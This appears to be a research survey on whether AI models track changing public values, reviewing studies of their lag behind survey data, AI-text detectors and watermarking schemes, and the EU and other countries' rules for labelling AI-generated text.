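The researchers compared the models' estimates with results from the World Values Survey. They used 40 countries surveyed at least three times between about 1999 and 2023, which gave 134 combinations of country and survey wave. Each model estimated how a population would answer ten questions or sets of questions. The prompt named the country and a year, only the country, or neither.

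The researchers then placed the real and estimated answers on a two-dimensional map. The first dimension runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience, to secular ones. The second runs from concern with economic and physical security to self-expression, which covers tolerance, gender equality and taking part in public life. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

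When the prompt named only the country, the models placed it an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units from its position in the latest survey, so they had a reasonable idea of where countries stand. For the 36 countries that had moved noticeably, Daryani and colleagues also found which survey each answer fitted best. On average, that survey was 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the latest one.

| Model | Average lag behind latest survey | Countries where latest survey fitted best | Share of real movement shown, ten countries with steady change | Reversals reproduced, out of six |
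|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 36% | 45% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 42% | 58% | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | About 57% | 68% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | About 57% | 56% | 1 |

The method probably overstates the lag. A model's answers can match an old survey but not a future one, so errors can only increase the measured lag. Picking one of each country's surveys at random would give an average lag of about 1.2 waves, compared with 0.97 for Claude. But averaged over all countries, every model's answers were closest to the latest survey, so the matches weren't random.

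The latest surveys are themselves old. Brazil's dates from 2018, so even a model that matched it perfectly would be giving an eight-year-old picture.

The fourth column of the table gives medians for countries such as Germany, Brazil and Turkey, whose values moved in a fairly constant direction. If a country's values had moved 0.40 units between its first and last surveys, Claude would typically have shown a move of 0.18 and Qwen one of 0.27. Across all 36 countries, the shortfall was smaller and statistically significant only for Claude and GPT. In four countries whose values had barely changed, every model showed slightly too much movement.

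One explanation is that the models apply a general trend towards secular and self-expression values to every country. To check this, Daryani and colleagues shuffled the order of each model's changes between survey years. If a model captured when a particular country had changed, its changes should fit the real ones better in the right order than in a shuffled one. Only Gemini passed every version of this test. Qwen showed the most movement in the steadily changing countries but did not capture its timing.

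A general trend doesn't help predict a country's values when they reverse direction, as they did in six countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe). A model counted as reproducing a reversal if it changed direction sharply at the right survey and moved at least half as far as the country did. The models did this in 4 of 24 cases. For Zimbabwe, Claude reversed direction almost completely at the right point but moved only 19% as far as the country did.

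Telling the models the year of the latest survey made almost no difference to their accuracy, so it didn't remove the lag. This isn't very surprising, since a question about a country already implies the present when it gives no year.

It is unclear why models lag. One reason may be that their training data cover decades of writing, and much of what people write about a country's values draws on older surveys and books. If so, a model trained on a corpus frozen in 2021 would lag too. With a lag of 4.5 to 7 years, it would describe American views on same-sex marriage as they were in about 2014 to 2016, when support was between 55% and 61%.

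These are again predictions of other people's answers, and a model's own values could be more or less up to date.

### One question, two dates

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test that compares answers to individual questions, which reveals changes that cancel out on a two-dimensional map. It uses 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries. Each pair gives one country's answers to the same question in an earlier and a later year. The surveys date from 1985 to 2022, and some come from a second programme, the International Social Survey Programme.

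The measure of change is the Wasserstein distance divided by its largest possible value, so 0 means the answers were identical. In Bangladesh, the share of people who thought army rule a "very bad" way to govern fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. The distance between those two years, including changes in the other answers, is about 0.25.

| Change in people's answers | Distance | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
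|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Up to 0.03 | 2,607 | 25% |
| Moderate | 0.03 to 0.10 | 5,535 | 53% |
| Strong | 0.10 to 0.20 | 1,828 | 18% |
| Very strong | 0.20 or more | 390 | 4% |

Most opinions moved only a little, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use an old survey as an anchor. The time between the two surveys varies, so the table does not give a yearly rate. Its results also depend on comparing all of the answers. "Very bad" was still the most common answer in Bangladesh in 2018. The most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the pairs that changed, so a developer who checked only that answer would miss most of the changes.

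Saha and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3, to predict the answers for both years. For each model, they dropped the quarter of questions it did worst on, so that ignorance of a country would not count as a failure to follow change. In 80–87% of the pairs with at least moderate change, both predictions were still closer to the real answers from the same year. Each prediction was closest to the real answers from its own year in only 9–15% of these pairs.

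When the prompt named no year, the models' answers fitted the newest survey best in 46–48% of cases. Daryani and colleagues found something similar, though choosing the best match from several years exaggerates the lag here too. Naming a year improved 20–44% of predictions and made about as many worse. It helped on average when people's answers had changed very strongly and the prompt named the earlier year. So the models contain some information about the past, but it mostly affects their predictions when people's answers have changed a lot.

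On questions about democracy, models predicted both years accurately for 71% of the pairs that had changed little but only 17% of those that had changed a lot. Where changes were large, accuracy in the World Values Survey data was 35% for Western countries and averaged 16% for the Middle East and North Africa and for South and Southeast Asia. A model that looks accurate on stable questions may therefore be badly out of date on questions where views have changed a lot.

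### Judging the present by past norms

Outdated values do the most harm when a model's answer is used as evidence of what people think now. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, proposes using language models to help courts and regulators estimate what ordinary people consider reasonable. In a negligence case, for example, a court asks whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable person would have. Arbel repeated three published experiments with models in place of people, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The models generally reproduced the direction of the human results but often got the size of the effects wrong.

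Arbel also describes an objection to the proposal. Training data fix a society's norms at one moment, so a model may reflect the views of past majorities rather than present ones, which Arbel calls "democratic lag". A model trained before the pandemic might, for example, judge negligence in 2025 by outdated norms. If a care worker with a bad cough went to work and infected a resident, many people might have called this dedication in 2019 but carelessness two years later. In one of Arbel's experiments, both people and models gave more weight to what others usually do than to the costs and benefits of a precaution, and judgments based on custom have to change when customs do.

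Even current majority opinion would not settle every case. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) says that conduct can stop being reasonable when circumstances change, but also that deciding what is reasonable is partly a judgment about how people should behave. Arbel similarly distinguishes two kinds of legal test, which negligence combines. Old opinions can give the wrong answer about whether an advertisement would mislead ordinary consumers. Popular opinion of any date matters less when the question is whether a precaution was worth its cost.

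In practice, what people would use instead of a frozen model may also be old. When the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "made in the USA" claims in 2020, it relied on a consumer survey about 25 years old because it couldn't afford a better one.

Arbel suggests labelling each model with its cutoff date, retraining it regularly for some uses and keeping it away from subjects on which attitudes are changing fast. The last is difficult because such subjects are hard to identify, and in 2025 nobody would have listed birth control as one.

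Some moral questions have few or no answers in older data. Gallup first asked in 2021 about the morality of changing one's gender, so a survey anchor with a 2020 cutoff would contain nothing from that series on the subject. AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, existed before 2022 but had far fewer users. They raise questions such as whether it is wrong for a married man to have a romantic relationship with one, and whether a company may change the personality of a companion that a lonely teenager depends on. Older writing includes plenty of fiction about such relationships, but very few judgments from people who had been in one or lived with someone who was.

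### Fixed values and current facts

A developer could try to fix only the values that change slowly and let the model look up current facts. The usual method is retrieval, in which a program searches recent documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt. The model would judge the care worker by an old principle, such as not endangering vulnerable people, but with current knowledge of how infections spread.

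Gallup's immigration polls give this idea some support. Gallup asks whether immigration should stay at its "present level", increase or decrease. Someone whose preferred number of immigrants never changes could answer "decrease" one year and "increase" the next because the level has changed. This may explain part of the 25-point drop in "decrease" answers between 2024 and 2025. Answers to the more general question of whether immigration is good for the country changed less. Between 2021 and 2024, the share calling it a "good thing" fell by 11 points, while the share wanting less immigration rose by 24. A model with a fixed preferred level of immigration could follow some of these swings if it were given the current level.

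Gallup's latest death penalty poll came after a failed execution in Tennessee, and campaigners told Newsweek that such failures were turning people against capital punishment. The campaigners have an interest in this explanation, and the poll can't confirm it. If they are right, an anchor that records support for the death penalty would keep the model's position fixed whatever it read about recent executions, while one that records a broader concern, such as avoiding needless suffering, would let the position change.

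Broad principles probably last longer, but they are harder to apply to specific cases. Americans' disapproval of affairs has been steady for a quarter of a century, but a model can't infer from that whether a relationship with a chatbot counts as an affair. More facts may not settle this, because people first have to decide what they object to in an affair.

The evidence from language models is thin. Naming a year in the prompt is the simplest way to update a model's facts, and in both studies it did little on average to make predictions more accurate. But a year gives a model little information, and neither team supplied recent documents or poll results. Daryani and colleagues also point out that a model may have learned more about a period than mentioning the date brings out. So developers shouldn't rely on putting today's date in the prompt, but retrieving recent information could still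 work. One test would be to give a model with a 2021 cutoff current immigration statistics and see whether its answers to Gallup's questions change as people's did.

Retrieval can also reintroduce AI influence. If about half of new online articles are AI-written, as Graphite estimates, many of the documents a model finds will be too, and news articles convey judgments about what matters as well as facts. Restricting searches to official statistics and court records would reduce the problem but leave out much of what people are arguing about.

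Another reply to the staleness objection is that developers can correct a lag they know about. A frozen corpus has a stated cutoff date, and a developer can compare its values with a newer survey question by question. Daryani and colleagues found that the lag differed between models and that average errors ranged from 0.09 units for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand, which nobody could have worked out from the models' release dates.

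Knowing the date of the values is not enough to correct them, though. Claude and GPT placed countries too far towards traditional values, which put them behind the general trend, but also too far towards self-expression, which put them ahead of it. Moving every answer six years along the trend would have made the second error worse. An accurate correction needs new answers from people, some of whom AI may have influenced by then.

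Correcting an old figure also requires separate answers from each group. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that most of the recent fall in support came from Republicans, while the views of Democrats and independents were largely stable. Lowering every group's 2021 figure by the national five points would correct too little for Republicans and introduce an error for almost everyone else.

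## Can detectors and watermarks separate human text from machine text?

A developer who wants more recent values than a frozen corpus can supply needs new writing, and has to separate what people wrote from what AI systems wrote. Detectors look for wording typical of AI, while watermark tests check for a hidden pattern that an AI developer deliberately adds.

### How a detector reaches a score

Many current detectors are language models trained on examples of human and AI text. Pangram, the company whose detectors appear in several of the web studies, started with human-written news, reviews, educational articles and Reddit stories. It used AI models to write a counterpart to each text and to edit the originals with 303 instructions, such as "Make this more descriptive". Because the company had the originals, it could label each edited version by how much it had been edited. The detector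 learned to predict these labels from the wording alone. Pangram's version 3.1 splits a new document into passages and gives each one a label and a score between 0 and 1.

Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. They use a language model to calculate the text's average surprisal per token, which is low when the words are easy to predict, as they tend to be in AI text. Perplexity, a common measure in this field, increases with average surprisal. Luo and colleagues did a similar calculation when they tested TypewriterLM for knowledge of later events.

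The user then chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it. A higher threshold flags less human text by mistake but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, calculated the best threshold for each kind of text. Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for excerpts from novels. A single threshold for the whole web is therefore a compromise, although the choice matters little when nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1.

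### How a watermark works

A language model often has several good options for the next word, and normally picks among them at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes using this freedom to leave a pattern in the text. Before the model picks each token, a program uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

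A person who writes without the key will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list and g is the number of green tokens in the text. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green and the count is 130. Chance predicts 100, so z = 30/√50, or about 4.2. Human text would exceed a threshold of 4 only about 3 times in 100,000, which still means around 30,000 mistakes in a billion human-written pages.

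Longer watermarked texts are easier to detect because z grows with the square root of T. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in this example, z is 2.1 at 50 tokens and 8.5 at 800. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token texts that averaged about 160 green tokens, and the test detected 98.4% of them.

The test mostly missed texts in which the model had little choice of words, often because it was reproducing text from its training data. After "Barack", the next word is almost always "Obama", whichever list it is on. Repetition can also cause false alarms. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name many times will collect extra green tokens, so the test should count each pair of words only once.

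### SynthID-Text and Claude's watermark

Google's SynthID-Text watermarks text by choosing each token through a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with eight candidates for the next token, all drawn from the model's usual probabilities. A function of a secret key and the preceding four tokens gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. The candidates compete in pairs, the higher number wins, and ties are broken at random. Each later round uses new 0s and 1s, and the final winner becomes the next token. To detect the watermark, a test averages these numbers over the whole text. Ordinary writing should score about 0.5, and watermarked writing should score higher.

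The method leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged on average when each match has two candidates. Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark, and the share of positive user ratings differed by 0.01%. Google then began watermarking Gemini's text.

SynthID-Text works only if the text is long enough and the model has enough freedom in its wording. The next word tends to be more predictable in more capable models, and training on human feedback can reduce the choice further. An opinion essay should still be easier to watermark than a list of facts, which helps anyone collecting text that expresses values. But the method also requires the developer's cooperation, and it is hard to enforce on people who run open models on their own computers.

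Claude uses a version of the same method with a different key, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with EU law and has since extended it to older models, but text those models wrote before the change is unmarked. Anthropic limits access to the test to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, along with some businesses that must check their own Claude output, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. That list does not clearly include rival companies collecting training data. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that OpenAI's watermarking focused mainly on images and audio in August 2026.

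A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote a text. A watermark shows that Claude probably processed the text, but not whose opinions it contains. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a person's essay translated by Claude would carry a full watermark even though the views in it are the person's.

### What gets through a filter

Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are AI-written. A detector catches 90% of them and has a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of the human texts. The filter removes 90 AI documents and 9 human ones. That leaves 10 AI documents among 901, or 1.1%. If half of the 1,000 documents are AI-written, 50 AI documents remain among 545, or about 9%. In general, the AI share after filtering is

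p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

where p is the AI share beforehand, s is the share of AI texts that the detector catches and f is its false positive rate.

Real detectors can do better or worse than this example. The table below takes its error rates for the free Open Pangram model from Visokay and colleagues, who measured them on English text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested the commercial Pangram 4.1 in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. The detector caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human-written English ones. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram.

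| Detector | AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI share left, from 10% | AI share left, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 1% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Open Pangram | 72.5% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 22.4% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 97% | 0% | 0.3% | 2.9% |

The starting shares are close to Pew's estimate for English web pages and Graphite's for new articles. The same detector can therefore leave a small share of machine text in an archive of the whole web but a much larger share in a collection of recent articles.

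The best results are also expensive. Desai and colleagues put the cost of Pangram 4.1 at $376 per 1,000 documents of about 750 words, the average length in their collection. Checking a billion such documents would cost $376 million with Pangram and $27 million with GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model that performed about as well when simply asked who had written a text.

A cheaper way to protect human writers is to discard a text only if two free detectors agree that AI wrote it. Visokay and colleagues found that the false positives of Open Pangram and Binoculars, a perplexity-based detector, were almost unrelated. Only 0.3% of 1.77 million old pages in English were flagged by both. But each detector misses more than a quarter of the AI texts on one large benchmark, and their misses only partly overlap, so requiring both to agree would catch only about 58% of those texts.

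A detector's average false positive rate can also be low even when its rate for one group is much higher. Suppose a group writes 5% of the human texts, and the detector flags 20% of its work but 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is just under 2%, but filtering out the flagged texts would remove a fifth of the group's work and reduce its share of the remaining human writing from 5% to 4.1%.

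The loss can also change the opinions recorded for the group. If its members are evenly split on a question but one side tends to argue in a formal style, the detector might flag 30% of that side's texts and 10% of the other's. The remaining texts would then show a split of 44% to 56%, and collecting more text in the same way would not fix this.

### Tests on unedited text

The leading commercial detectors make very few mistakes on texts written entirely by humans or entirely by AI. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages written by four AI models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. The research group Epoch AI tested detector versions from June 2026 on 495 passages by well-known writers and 297 AI passages from simple prompts.

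| Test | Human texts flagged: Pangram | Human texts flagged: GPTZero | AI texts missed: Pangram | AI texts missed: GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, by genre | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2% | 0–7% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 |

Jabarian and Imas tuned each detector's threshold on the same passages they tested, which makes the results look better than they would on new passages. Finding zero false positives in Epoch AI's 495 human passages also doesn't rule out a true rate of up to 0.6%. That figure assumes the passages are independent, but they came from only 99 authors.

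Other detectors did worse. Originality.ai, another commercial product, flagged 16 of Epoch AI's 165 human fiction passages. In Jabarian and Imas's test, an older open detector trained to recognise GPT-2 flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre.

Ordinary web pages are messier than these samples. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, but it flagged a much larger share of old web pages. The errors clustered within particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them. Pangram warns that lists, instructions and templated writing are more likely to be falsely flagged, and advises removing headers and footers first. Its commercial detector flagged almost no old pages, so not all detectors have this weakness.

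AI text is harder to detect in languages other than English. On one multilingual benchmark, Open Pangram caught 36% of non-English AI texts and the commercial Pangram 4 caught 71%. A filter that works well on the English part of a corpus could leave much more AI text in the other languages.

All of these tests used text whose authors were not trying to hide its origin, and deliberate evasion can make detectors considerably less reliable.

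Research by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer shows that people who know AI writing well can recognise it too, but Jabarian and Imas, who cite this work, consider the method impractical for large amounts of text. At three minutes per document, checking a billion documents would take about 25,000 years of full-time work. Checking 10,000 essays for a small anchor would take only 500 hours, so expert readers could review the texts that matter most or the ones a detector has flagged.

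### Edited and jointly written text

Detectors flag many human texts after light editing by AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), AI models refined the wording of human-written research abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the unrefined abstracts from 2013–2015.

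Whether these are errors depends on what the developer wants to exclude. An AI changed the wording, but the researchers did the work and reached the conclusions themselves. The benchmarks also differ on this point. The ones Desai and colleagues used count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including a set whose lightest edits changed about 2% of the words. Pangram uses the label only above a certain amount of editing.

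Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 258 English essays and scientific texts that people wrote jointly with AI. The models supplied a median of 77% of the tokens. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these texts and Binoculars only 34%, although the two catch similar shares of fully AI-written text. Short passages are even harder to classify. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which detectors did poorly when human and AI sentences alternated often or when people had edited the AI's sentences.

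Some detectors label such texts "mixed", but a developer who discards everything with that label will lose more human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI", but their false positive rates rose when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels as positives, and Pangram's rose much more than GPTZero's.

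### Writers working in a second language

The best-known evidence of unfair detection is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English-test essays by Chinese students as machine-written, compared with 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders (summarised in Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, *Different Time, Different Language*, 2026). The Chinese students' essays had low perplexity, perhaps because a limited vocabulary makes words easier to predict. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the word choices in these essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them (described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems*, 2025).

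Those detectors are now old, and results from newer tests are more mixed. Al Ali and colleagues tested three kinds of detector, one of them commercial, and found no systematic bias against people writing in Czech as a second language. Learners' essays were less predictable than those of native schoolchildren, because grammar mistakes outweighed the effect of a smaller vocabulary. Genre made a much bigger difference. A simple detector trained mostly on news and magazine articles flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020–2021 as machine-written, compared with 8.7% of learners' essays and 6.2% of native speakers'. The difference between the two groups of essays could be due to chance.

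Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts by people writing in English as a second language. For manuscripts from 2018–2022, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method that measures only how highly a language model ranks each word. The researchers also tested versions that professional editors had corrected.

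| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |

The editors were people, and company rules let them use AI only to catch mechanical errors, yet their changes made some detectors rate the text as more likely to be machine-written and others as less likely. One author works for the editing company. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it shows that style affects the result but not that these detectors treat second-language writers worse.

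Neither study tested Pangram or GPTZero on second-language English. Pangram says version 3.3 produces fewer false positives on such writing, but this is the company's own assessment. A developer could test any detector on essays of known date by the groups the anchor is meant to represent. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, also covers dialect and political leaning, and political bias would be especially damaging in a record of values.

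### Is there a limit to detection?

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that even the best possible detector gets weaker as AI text becomes more like human text. Let A be the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5. The theorem states that

A ≤ 1/2 + D − D²/2,

where D is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. This distance is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If D is 0.9, the best possible A is 0.995, but if D is 0.1, it is only 0.595. A watermark gets round the problem by making AI text statistically different on purpose.

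*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replies that small differences add up over a longer sample. Suppose 50% of human sentences and 60% of AI sentences have some feature, and the sentences are independent. D is 0.1 for a single sentence, about 0.68 for 100 sentences, and about 0.96 for 400, which raises the limit on A to 0.999. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that a similar result holds when the sentences aren't independent. But if the two kinds of text were identical, no sample would be long enough to tell them apart.

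So far, AI text has stayed distinctive. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could identify the company behind text from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models 99.8% of the time. But human writing could become more like AI writing as people pick up its vocabulary.

Detecting AI text in values data is difficult in practice because people often express opinions in short comments and reviews. Visokay and colleagues consider current detectors unreliable on very short passages. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still worked fairly well below 50 words, but Pangram 3.1 only accepts texts of at least 75 words. A developer could combine one person's comments into a longer sample if the person used AI for either all of them or none.

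### What filtering does to a record of values

Even a perfect detector of AI wording would be the wrong tool for some texts. Desai and colleagues distinguish who had the ideas in a text from who wrote the prose. Either can be a human or an AI, which gives four combinations.

| Ideas | Prose | A filter for AI prose | For a record of people's own views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Keeps it | Worth keeping |
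| Person | AI | Usually removes it | Often worth keeping |
| AI | Person | Keeps it | Poor evidence |
| AI | AI | Removes it | Poor evidence |

The record would therefore lose much of the writing that people polish or translate with AI, even when the opinions are their own. It could also lose human writing that merely sounds like AI. The AI models in Desai and colleagues' tests treated hedged statements as a sign of AI prose, so a weak detector that did the same could remove cautious writers' work and keep that of blunt writers. The best detectors now make so few errors on fully human text that the loss of AI-edited writing is probably the larger problem.

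A filter keeps human-written text even when it repeats AI views. In one dataset, people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas. Pangram 4.1 correctly classified the prose as human in 96% of the stories it was tested on, but the ideas came from the model.

Detecting ideas separately from prose might help with both problems. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI ideas in 98% of those human-written stories, and human ideas in 99% of texts with AI prose. Gemini 4 Argon recognised only 30% of the AI ideas in the stories, so accuracy depends heavily on the model. This approach would also have an AI decide which human views to admit to the anchor.

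A plot written by a model is also easier to recognise than a model's influence on someone's opinions. Someone who has adopted a chatbot's view of immigration may defend it with arguments that people were already making in 2015, so either kind of detector could miss the influence.

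## Do AI labelling laws give developers a usable filter?

A detector can only estimate whether a text came from an AI system, but several governments now require AI companies to mark their systems' output. A developer collecting recent human writing could therefore discard any marked text. The European Union's rules require a mark in the words themselves.

### What the EU requires for text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that offer AI systems, must mark the output in a form software can read and give people a way to check for the mark. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking. Deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally, must put a visible label on some of the text they publish. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover,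 whichever is higher.

The law doesn't prescribe a technique, so most companies will turn to the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain which texts the law covers. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. The two documents treat text as follows.

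| What the AI system produces | Hidden mark expected |
|---|---|
| Plain text of more than 200 tokens | Watermark |
| Plain text of up to 200 tokens | None |
| Text in a file that can hold metadata | Watermark and digitally signed metadata |
| Summary, or a rewrite that changes style and meaning | Same as for new text |
| Grammar correction, light polishing or translation | None |
| Computer code, including comments in it | None |

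Plain text gets only one mark because it has nowhere to store metadata. The limit of 200 tokens is about 150 words, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, and many online comments and reviews are shorter than that. A chatbot could write a thousand separate 100-word comments on immigration without the Code requiring a mark in any of them. A single long reply containing all of them would need a watermark, but each comment would be hard to test once it was posted alone.

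Companies can also mark more than the law requires. The guidelines exempt translations, for example, but Claude's translations carry a watermark anyway. Suppose two people write essays in Polish and have them translated, one by Claude and one by a system that doesn't mark translations. A developer who discards every marked text would lose the first essay and keep the second, although both express a person's own views.

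### When an editor can leave the label off

The duty to label text visibly is much narrower than the duty to mark it. It covers text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the courts. It does not cover fantasy novels, most advertising, or anything a private person posts for non-professional reasons.

Even an AI-generated news article needs no visible label if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has had real control over it. The European Commission expects a reviewer to examine the substance and at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling isn't enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the article, the exemption no longer applies.

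According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), publishers that follow the Code have to document how they organise these reviews, but don't have to document each one. An outsider who finds an unlabelled article therefore can't tell whether a journalist wrote it or a chatbot drafted it and an editor checked it.

This is a serious gap for anyone collecting evidence of human values, because edited newspapers and magazines are among the sources they most want to use. An editor could check every fact in an AI-written column on assisted dying and publish it without a label, even if no person had thought through its argument. The exemption makes sense for the law's purpose, which is to prevent deception and keep somebody answerable for what is published. The exemption does not apply to the hidden mark, so the column should still contain a watermark when the chatbot produces it.

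### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, and 103 of them had signed the part for providers. The European Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Its list doesn't include xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. If any of these four offers a system in the EU, it must still obey Article 50 and show in some other way that it complies.

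Anthropic, one of the signatories, applies its watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark by region. CyberInsider reports that the mark also appears when customers use Claude through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. This matters for a filter because a firm that publishes thousands of articles a month is more likely to use an API or cloud service than to copy replies from a chat window.

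The extension for older systems ended only on 2 December, so it is too early to know how much new text on the web carries a mark.

### Rules in other countries

China, South Korea, India and California also have labelling rules, but only the first two cover text.

| Place | Is text covered? | Kind of mark | In force from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, with the exemptions above | Hidden, plus a visible label on some published text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
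| China | Yes | Visible, plus hidden metadata in files | 1 September 2025 | Set by existing internet and data laws |
| South Korea | Yes | Visible or machine-readable | 22 January 2026 | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year |
| India | No, only audio and visual material | Visible, plus metadata where feasible | 20 February 2026 | Platforms can lose their protection from liability for users' posts |
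| California | No, only images, video and audio | Hidden, plus a visible label if the user wants one | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |

CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, calls the Californian law very similar to the EU's. That comparison is fair for pictures and sound, but the Californian law doesn't help developers filter text.

China's visible labels could be easier to use than the EU's hidden ones. Under the national standard, a text label must be words or a superscript mark, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. A program can search for these words without a secret key. However, China's rules let users request a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it and the company keeps a record for at least six months. China also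 requires a hidden mark in the file's metadata, but this is lost when someone copies the text.

### From a chatbot to a training set

Suppose an employee of a housing charity asks Claude for a paragraph about rent control, pastes it into the charity's blog and adds the EU's "AI" icon. A web crawler later saves the page, and a developer extracts the text for training.

| Stage | Watermark in the words | Visible label |
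|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply | Present | Not yet added |
| Blog post | Present, but weaker if the employee edits the paragraph | Icon next to the text |
| Web crawl | Unchanged | A link to the icon in the page's code |
| Text extraction | Unchanged | Often lost along with menus and captions |
| Training set | Present, but unreadable without access to Claude's detector | Gone, unless the developer recorded it earlier |

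If the employee had exported the paragraph as a document, the file could also have carried signed metadata, but pasting the words into the blog would not have copied that metadata.

The developer could keep the visible label by looking for it before extracting the text. According to PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the Code calls for labels that work with assistive technology, so an icon should come with a description that screen readers can find, and a crawler could find it too. But the wording and placement of labels will differ between countries, and an article about AI may contain the phrase "AI-generated" even if a person wrote it.

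The watermark lasts longer than the icon because it is made of the words, but ordinary editing can still hide it. Suppose the paragraph was watermarked with the simple green-list scheme and has 300 tokens, 65% of them green, where chance predicts half. The test gives a z-score of 5.2, above a threshold of 4. If the employee cuts half the paragraph, the score falls to 3.7 and the test misses the watermark. The score also falls to 3.7 if the employee keeps the whole paragraph and writes another 300 tokens around it, because the human words dilute the pattern. Testing each paragraph separately would solve the dilution problem, but it would take many more tests and so produce more false alarms.

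Some people will remove the mark on purpose. CREATe describes a tool that, according to its developer, Guillaume Meyer, strips the watermark from Claude's text. Meyer says he made it because he dislikes how Claude does its watermarking, but others could use it to pass off Claude's writing as their own.

### A missing mark is weak evidence

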